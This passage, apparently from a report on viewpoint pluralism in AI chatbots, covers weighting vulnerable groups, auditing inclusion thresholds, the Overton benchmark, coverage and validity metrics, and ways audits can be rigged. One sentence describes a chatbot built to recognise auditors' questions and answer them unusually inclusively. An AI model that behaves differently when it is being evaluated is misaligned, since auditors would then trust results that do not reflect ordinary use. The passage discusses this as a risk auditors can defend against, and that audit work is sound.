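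Official recognition can also protect the organisations that already have it. In *Cegolea v. Romania* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had discriminated against a candidate from the Italian minority. Her organisation had to meet a requirement that did not apply to the one already in parliament.

An AI developer could avoid a permanent list of vulnerable groups by looking at evidence on each question. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that stakes must be measured separately for every pair of options, because a person may have much to lose in one choice and nothing in another. The wheelchair user has an unusually high stake in euthanasia law but probably not in tariffs. MacKinnon describes a 1982 case in which the US Supreme Court exempted the Socialist Workers Party from disclosing its campaign contributions because officials and private parties had a history of harassing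 it. The court relied on a record of this harassment, which outsiders could check.

Some of the most vulnerable people can't speak for themselves, so a survey will miss them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that trustees represent young children and people with severe cognitive disabilities. The trustee should be whoever is most likely to judge the person's interests correctly, which need not be a relative. In the euthanasia debate, a developer might draw on evidence from doctors, carers and disability organisations about patients who cannot express a wish. The developer should attribute these claims to the people making them, since a trustee can be wrong.

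### When both sides claim to be victims

If vulnerability brings a group more weight, groups have a reason to exaggerate it, and a group that claims only what it can prove would lose weight to those that exaggerate. Suppose people split 90 to 10 and a developer multiplies the smaller group's weight by nine because its members have more at stake. The two groups then have equal weight. If the larger group persuades the developer that its members deserve the same multiplier, the split returns to 90 to 10.

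One way to discourage exaggerated claims would be to limit how many each group can make. Angell and Huseby discuss a proposal by the political theorists Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power, which each person could divide among the decisions that matter most to them. Angell and Huseby reject it because a person's influence on one decision would depend on unrelated ones. The idea still has some appeal as a check on exaggeration, because a group that could request extra space on only a few subjects would have to choose those where it had most at stake.

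Sometimes there are vulnerable groups on both sides of a question. Disabled people may face pressure to die if euthanasia is legal, and dying patients may suffer for weeks if it isn't. Giving either group extra weight would amount to taking a side. The AI's answer should include both risks and the evidence for each, and leave readers to compare them.

### Dissenters inside a vulnerable group

Members of a vulnerable group also disagree with one another. Some disabled people support legal euthanasia and resent campaigners who claim to speak for all disabled people. Disagreement is harder to notice in a conservative religious minority, where the public spokesmen are often older men, and women who contradict them may face serious consequences.

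Extra weight can make such women worse off. Suppose a religious minority makes up 10 per cent of the population, and 40 per cent of its members, mostly women, reject its leaders' view of divorce. With proportional weight in a 200-word answer, the leaders' view gets 12 words and the dissenters' view gets 8. If the developer counts each member of the minority three times, the minority gets 50 words. If all 50 go to the leaders' view, the dissenters' view gets none instead of 8.

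Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that not everyone who is unhappy in a religion or a patriarchal family can easily leave. A person who leaves can lose her relatives, her income and her place in society, so they want members to have a say inside the group as well. Weighting by stakes can help dissenters within a group because stakes are assessed for each person. A woman whom the group's divorce rules could leave without support has more at stake than a man who publicly defends those rules.

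In 1985 India's Supreme Court ordered the former husband of Shah Bano, a Muslim woman in her seventies, to keep supporting her. Many Muslim leaders objected that the court was interfering with their religious law, and in 1986 Parliament passed an act that appeared to limit such support to about three months after a divorce. A chatbot that treated the leaders' objection as the Muslim view would leave out Shah Bano, whose income was in dispute, and the Muslims who agreed with the court.

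Shah Bano later publicly rejected the judgment she had won, and people still disagree about how freely she did so. Brighouse and Fleurbaey ask how a democracy should respond when women support decisions that keep them subordinate, but they don't resolve the question. A developer can't tell from a survey whether a woman sincerely agrees with her community's leaders or has learned that disagreeing is unsafe. The developer can report what women in the community say, including those who support the leaders, and mention any evidence that the women are under pressure.

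## How an outsider could check the threshold

An outsider can estimate a chatbot's inclusion threshold without seeing its code or training data. They can survey people on a set of questions to learn how common each view is, put the same questions to the chatbot, and ask the holders of each view whether its answers represent them. If large groups feel represented and small ones don't, the threshold is the population share that separates them, even if the developer's published rules give a different figure.

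### The steps of an audit

1. Fix the population, the questions and the length of the answers in advance.
2. Ask a random sample of the population to write down their views and vote on one another's statements.
3. Group people who vote alike, and record each group's share.
4. Put each question to the chatbot many times, in new conversations and with varied wording.
5. Ask members of every group how well the answers represent their own view.
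6. Plot representation against group share and find where it drops.

Step 5 relies on members because other people are too quick to accept that an answer covers the group's view. A reader might think that "some worry about vulnerable people" covers the wheelchair user's objection to euthanasia, when she would say that it misses her point. Some people also say yes more readily than others, so each group should rate two extra answers without knowing which they are, one written by a member and one that leaves out the group's view. Those ratings show how high and low the group's scores can realistically go.

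### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An auditor wants to know which views appear in an AI's answers when adults in one country ask whether euthanasia should be legal. A survey finds six groups, and the auditor limits answers to 200 words.

The auditor needs at most about 0.96/e² observations to estimate a percentage to within a margin e with 95 per cent confidence. For a margin of 10 percentage points that is 96, or about 100 members of each group. A random survey would have to reach 2,500 people to find 100 members of a 4 per cent group, and 10,000 for a 1 per cent group. The auditor can save money by asking 10,000 people one short screening question and then paying 100 from each group, 600 in all, to rate answers.

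By the same formula, an outsider needs about 100 answers from the chatbot. If a view appears in none of them, it probably appears in fewer than 3 per cent of the answers the chatbot would give. Each member rates five of the 100 answers, so every answer gets about five ratings from each group.

| View | Group share | Answers that mention it | Ratings of "mostly" or "fully" represented |
|---|---|---|---|
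| Broad right to euthanasia | 50% | 100 of 100 | 84% |
| Nobody may end a human life | 22% | 98 | 76% |
| Disabled people will face pressure | 15% | 81 | 66% |
| Withdraw treatment, but no lethal injection | 8% | 37 | 31% |
| Leave it to families | 4% | 6 | 12% |
| No withdrawal of treatment either | 1% | 0 | 9% |

Representation falls below half when a group's share is somewhere between 15 and 8 per cent. A straight line between those two points crosses 50 per cent at a share of about 12 per cent. No answer mentions the smallest group's view, so its score of 9 per cent doesn't show that the chatbot sometimes includes that view. The group's members would probably give a similar score to the comparison answer that leaves their view out.

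One question gives only six data points, and the 8 per cent group may have done badly because its view is hard to explain briefly. Forty questions would give about 240 data points, enough to fit a curve. The 4,000 answers would cost little, but paying 600 raters $13 an hour for 20 minutes each would cost $2,600 per question, or about $100,000 for forty, before any screening.

If the curve has no clear drop, the system has no simple size threshold, and the auditor should look for another explanation, such as how much published text supports each view.

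### The Overton benchmark

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) carried out most of these steps on eight models. They recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of their 60 questions, 15 were about political issues such as gun control and 45 about subjects such as family, religion and work.

Each participant answered three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. Participants wrote a short statement of their own view, then rated from 1 to 5 how well each of the eight models' answers represented it. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

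Software then grouped people by their votes, using a method adapted from Polis, a platform for large online discussions. The method places people who vote alike near each other, starts a new group for anyone far from every existing group, and merges groups that are very similar. It compares two people only on statements both voted on. The researchers tried many settings for each question and kept the one that separated the groups most clearly. On average, people approved 85 per cent of the statements from their own group and 49 per cent of those from other groups.

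A model covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give its answer an average rating of at least 4, meaning "mostly represented". For each question,

coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found.

The OvertonScore is a model's average coverage over all the questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it. On gun control, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of the six viewpoints, so its unweighted coverage was 0.33. About 66 per cent of participants held one of those two, so its weighted score was 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the viewpoints.

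The researchers adjusted the overall scores for the difficulty of the questions.

| Model | Score | Weighted score | Score on political questions | Score on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
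| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

A typical answer left out about six viewpoints in ten. All eight models' answers combined still left out about three in ten. The models' ranking depends heavily on the questions, since DeepSeek V3 came last on politics and first on everything else. Newer models have replaced all eight.

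An answer that covered only the largest group on each question would have a weighted score of 0.52, higher than every model except DeepSeek V3. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that members of a large group disagree more about whether an answer represents them. Averaging their ratings may add to this effect. If six members of a group of ten rate an answer 5 and the other four rate it 1, the average is 3.4 and the viewpoint counts as unrepresented, although most of the group felt fully represented.

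#### Did size matter?

The correlation between a group's size and its average rating was 0.249, so size accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in average ratings. If this result is taken at face value, these models had no clear size threshold.

But this study could easily have missed a threshold, and an audit of thresholds needs far more people per question. The study had about 60 people per question, split into seven to ten groups on average, so many groups were tiny. On the question about Russia as an ally, some models covered four of the eight viewpoints, but those four accounted for only 6.8 per cent of participants, or about four people, so only one person held each view. That person's rating decided whether a model covered the view, yet the view counted as much in the unweighted score as the largest group's. If one participant in 60 holds a view, its true share could also be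 anywhere from nearly zero to about 9 per cent.

#### Replacing people with an AI judge

The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the political questions. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Predicting each rating from the average of that person's ratings for the other seven answers was almost as accurate, with an average error of 0.70 points.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.88 between the model rankings based on human ratings and those that used the judge. Each ranking that used the judge replaced only one model's human ratings with predicted scores and kept the human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking, mainly because Gemini put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and people put it seventh. An AI judge might help a developer choose between drafts,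 but like the judge of deliberation summaries, it is too unreliable to replace a group's own members.

### Longer answers and views that nobody holds

The Overton benchmark has no penalty for length, so a 3,000-word answer could score a perfect 1.0 by listing every view. A chatbot could therefore appear more inclusive than its rivals just by writing longer answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the effect of verbosity to future work. An auditor should compare systems at the same length, or report each one's threshold at several lengths, such as 100, 300 and 1,000 words.

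A system can also raise its coverage by adding views that nobody holds. For this reason, Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that an evaluation should pair coverage with validity. If H is the set of views that people hold and M is the set in the model's answer, then

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|.

Suppose people hold five views. An answer that gives four views, three of them among those five, has 60 per cent coverage and 75 per cent validity. An answer that lists twenty views, including all five, has 100 per cent coverage but only 25 per cent validity. The auditor has to merge paraphrases before counting, or an answer could gain credit for stating one view three times.

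Checking validity with a survey can wrongly count against very small groups. If a survey of 1,000 people reaches no Samaritans, an answer that includes their view of Mount Gerizim appears to contain a view that nobody holds. An auditor should look for other evidence that people hold a view before marking it as invalid.

Even a good sample of human answers won't cover everything that people think. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) therefore uses a second group of people as the standard for models. When participants suggested unusual uses for everyday objects, the second group's ideas matched 89 per cent of the first group's. Five small open models matched 21 per cent on average at a low temperature and 50 per cent at a higher one. The higher temperature also reduced the share of the models' ideas that fell within the human range, from 97 to 92 per cent.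 The models fell furthest behind people on the most unusual human responses. These were creative tasks, but an audit of opinions could use a second sample in the same way.

Developers can also train directly for coverage. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for matching a list of human-reviewed perspectives, making each perspective distinct and following a set format. One model averaged 47 on their test after this training, compared with 27 when the untrained model was asked for several perspectives. This suggests that low coverage is fixable. But the reward did not include validity, so a model was not penalized for adding a distinct perspective that nobody holds. An auditor should measure both coverage and validity, and keep some questions secret so that developers can't train on them.

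### Benchmarks built from public discussions

Some researchers avoid the cost of a survey by collecting views from existing discussions. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, used about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal dilemmas. Their software breaks comments into single claims and groups similar ones. A language model then checks which groups of claims appear in an answer.

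In one study, models covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. They also became worse at judging popularity. When GPT-4.1 had to pick the more popular of two opinions about a personal dilemma, its accuracy fell from 77.4 to 71.2 per cent after the user stated a belief. Auditors should therefore ask some questions as a neutral user and others as a committed supporter of one side, because a group might pass the threshold only when the user seems neutral.

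In their published exchange with peer reviewers, Mundada and colleagues said that their matching software agreed with human raters on 80 of 100 test pairs. When it was wrong, it mostly treated related but different opinions as the same. Such a mistake would hide the omission of a view like the doctor's, which depends on the difference between switching off a ventilator and giving an injection.

One reviewer objected that the researchers measured coverage across several answers to the same question, although a user normally sees only one. Another reviewer pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. A sect whose members don't use Reddit would be missing from the reference set, so a system could omit it and still get a perfect score.

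*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) took its reference views from human-written reviews. Even models that covered a wide range of topics did not raise them as often as people did. Larger models did not always cover more topics, as a model with one billion parameters generally covered more than GPT-4.1.

*PERSPECTRA* (2026) tested whether models could count the distinct opinions in a set, match opinions that agreed, and tell which side an argument was on. People did clearly better than every model on all three tasks. An auditor who uses a language model to group opinions should therefore have people check a sample of the groups.

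Wu and Bodhwani searched for work published up to October 2026 and found only four studies that tested whether answers covered the range of views in a clearly defined population. None of the four compared countries or subgroups, so the search found no such test for disabled people, for example.

### The companies' own bias tests

AI companies run their own tests of political bias, mostly based on the divide between left and right in the United States. In 2025 OpenAI described a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The prompts' wording ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and a language model graded the answers for five kinds of bias, including giving one side more coverage. Anthropic published a test that year with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair makes the same request from opposite political positions, and a model grades whether the two answers are equally helpful.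 Meta said it wanted Llama 4 to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue", and that the model showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3.

These tests can reveal unequal treatment of two large camps, and outsiders can repeat Anthropic's because the company released its prompts. But the tests can't detect a missing third view. A chatbot that gave one paragraph to supporters of euthanasia and one to religious opponents could pass all of them without mentioning the wheelchair user's objection. Some questions, such as whether Jains may fast to death, also have no Democratic and Republican sides to balance.

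Poole-Dayan and colleagues make the same criticism of Model Slant, an academic test in which Americans judge which party an answer favours. They compared it with their own benchmark on seven models and the 15 political questions. Models that people saw as less slanted tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off, but the result suggests that the two tests measure different things. Llama 4 also scored slightly lower than Llama 3.3 on coverage, so Meta reduced political lean without adding viewpoints.

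### Checking an answer against the voting axioms

If a provider claims that its answers satisfy justified representation (JR), an auditor can check this exactly for any answer. The auditor needs a list of candidate statements and a record of who accepts each one.

1. Set aside everyone who accepts at least one statement in the answer.
2. For each statement outside the answer, count how many of the remaining people accept it.
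3. If any count is n/k or more, the answer violates JR.

In the euthanasia example, the answer made up of the majority's five statements has a highest count of 22, above the limit of 20. Replacing one of those statements with "nobody may end a human life" lowers the highest count to 15.

The highest count is more informative than a pass or fail because it gives the size of the largest cohesive group that the answer leaves out. An auditor can compare it with any threshold, including a fixed 5 or 10 per cent. The calculation is also quick, since with 1,000 people and 200 statements a computer has to look up at most 200,000 votes.

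Extended justified representation (EJR), which entitles large groups to several places, is much harder to check. The auditor has to consider every set of statements that a group might share. With 200 statements, there are about 2.5 billion sets of five, which a computer can handle, but more than 10²⁷ sets of twenty. Aziz and colleagues proved that checking EJR is coNP-complete, which means no method is fast in every case unless P = NP. Checking proportional justified representation, an axiom between JR and EJR in strength, is equally hard.

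Auditors can instead check EJR+, a stronger axiom that Brill and Peters proposed in *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* (2023). For each statement outside the answer and each number ℓ from 1 to k, the auditor counts the people who accept that statement but accept fewer than ℓ statements in the answer. If any count is at least ℓ·n/k, the answer fails. With 200 statements and five places, this takes about 1,000 counts. Any answer that passes also satisfies EJR. The greedy answer on euthanasia violates EJR, so it fails this test too.

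Passing any of these tests shows only that the answer is fair relative to the listed statements and the people surveyed. If the highest count is just below n/k, the answer might still fail in the whole population.

### How people could rig an audit

Campaigners, developers and rivals would have reasons to influence an audit, and a small number of fake participants can change its result. Suppose a group makes up 30 of 1,000 respondents and the threshold is 5 per cent. Adding 22 fake members raises the group's share to 5.1 per cent. Fake members can also distort the ratings. If 24 of a group's 40 raters say that an answer represents them, adding nine fake raters who say it doesn't reduces the share from 60 to 49 per cent. Adding fake participants is much harder when auditors recruit from random home addresses than when they recruit volunteers online.

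The auditor can change the result without faking anything, by redrawing the groups. Suppose a chatbot covers three of six groups, so it scores 50 per cent. Merging the three missing groups into one called "other objections" raises the score to 75 per cent, while splitting each missing group in two lowers it to 33 per cent. The auditor should publish the grouping method before collecting any answers, and afterwards show how much the result changes under other reasonable groupings.

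Campaigners could also flood the survey with near-identical statements, so that participants use up their votes on copies. In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) simulated a similar attack on an online system that chooses which arguments to show people before they vote. Each run had 1,000 simulated voters and a proposal such as a basic income, with 30 possible reasons for it and 30 against. Voters saw up to 20 arguments per side.

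The designed rule ranked an argument by how many people had endorsed it, plus some credit for links to other popular arguments. The researchers compared it with choosing arguments at random. The attackers repeatedly wrote arguments that used the same two reasons, and linked these arguments to the most popular ones.

| Attackers' share of voters | Reasons covered by the designed rule | Reasons covered by random choice |
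|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 82% |
| 10% | 61% | 65% |
| 25% | 37% | 44% |

Under attack, the random lists covered more reasons because attackers could inflate an argument's popularity, which random choice ignores. But the designed rule put varied arguments nearer the top. When a quarter of voters were attackers, the rule's first five arguments covered 32 per cent of the reasons, against 19 per cent for random lists. The rule also showed far more of the arguments that people had endorsed. Random choice is therefore a useful comparison for an auditor, but not clearly a better way to choose what people read.

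The designed rule helped defend against attacks by giving a link little credit unless many different people had made it. Under the largest attack, coverage fell to about 37 per cent with this discount and 22 per cent without it. About four-fifths of the damage came from repetition rather than the volume of new material, so an auditor should merge near-identical statements before anyone votes on them.

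The damage was also more uneven than the average showed. When attackers made up 15 per cent of voters, average coverage was 52 per cent, but 58 per cent of voters saw fewer than half the reasons on at least one side. An audit should therefore report the result for the worst-represented group as well as the average. Syed and colleagues assumed that nobody could vote twice or invent a voter, so their defence does not protect against fake participants.

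A developer could make its chatbot recognise an auditor's questions and give unusually inclusive answers to them. Auditors can reduce this risk by using ordinary accounts and wording their questions as real users do.

### What a provider would have to publish

An audit can show that a group's view is missing, but it takes information from the provider to show whether the omission breaks the provider's own rule. For general answers, the provider would need to publish:

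- the population it counts and the smallest group share it tries to include
- the number of places or words in a standard answer
- the number of annotators per training example, the value of β and the sampling settings
- the model's version and default instructions, with the date of every change
- every exception to the size rule, with the reason for it

For outsiders to check the threshold, a chatbot provider would have to let them send thousands of test questions. Syed and colleagues' system stores every list of arguments with the time and settings, so anyone can later reconstruct why a voter saw it. A chatbot provider can't publish its users' conversations, but it could publish a dated archive of answers to a fixed set of questions.

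A single pass mark wouldn't suit all three of the difficult kinds of group.

| Group | What the provider publishes | What the auditor tests |
|---|---|---|
| Small sects | When a general answer should mention a small group, and the sources for each description | Accuracy, and the quality of help for members who ask |
| Extremist positions | Which aims it won't promote, and whether it will still describe and explain them | Whether similar aims get similar treatment, however many supporters they have |
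| Vulnerable groups | Which concerns are exempt from the size rule, and the evidence about what is at stake | Whether the concern appears, and whether the same group is missing from many answers |

**For a sect**, a random sample would include too few members, so the auditor would recruit through congregations and also look for former members and dissenters. A sensible standard is that members rate help with their own religion about as highly as members of large religions do. The auditor should also check how old the AI's information is. If a provider had published its source for the Jehovah's Witnesses' teaching on blood, an auditor could easily have seen whether the description predated the changes of 2026.

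Supporters of an extremist group may rate an explanation of its views as accurate only if it advocates them, so historians and the people the group threatens are better judges. The auditor could then ask the chatbot for persuasive material on pairs of positions with equally harmful aims, one with many supporters and one with few. If the chatbot refuses only the unpopular one, its rule depends on group size, regardless of the published policy. Publishing the exact wording of all the refusal rules would help people evade them, so the provider could publish the aims it won't promote and show auditors the detailed rules in confidence.

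The auditor needs to recruit more raters from a vulnerable group than a proportional sample of the population would include, and should report disagreements within the group. For example, of 100 disabled raters, 60 might oppose legal euthanasia and 40 support it. An answer that satisfied all the opponents and none of the supporters would still score 60 per cent overall, so the auditor should publish the results for opponents and supporters separately.
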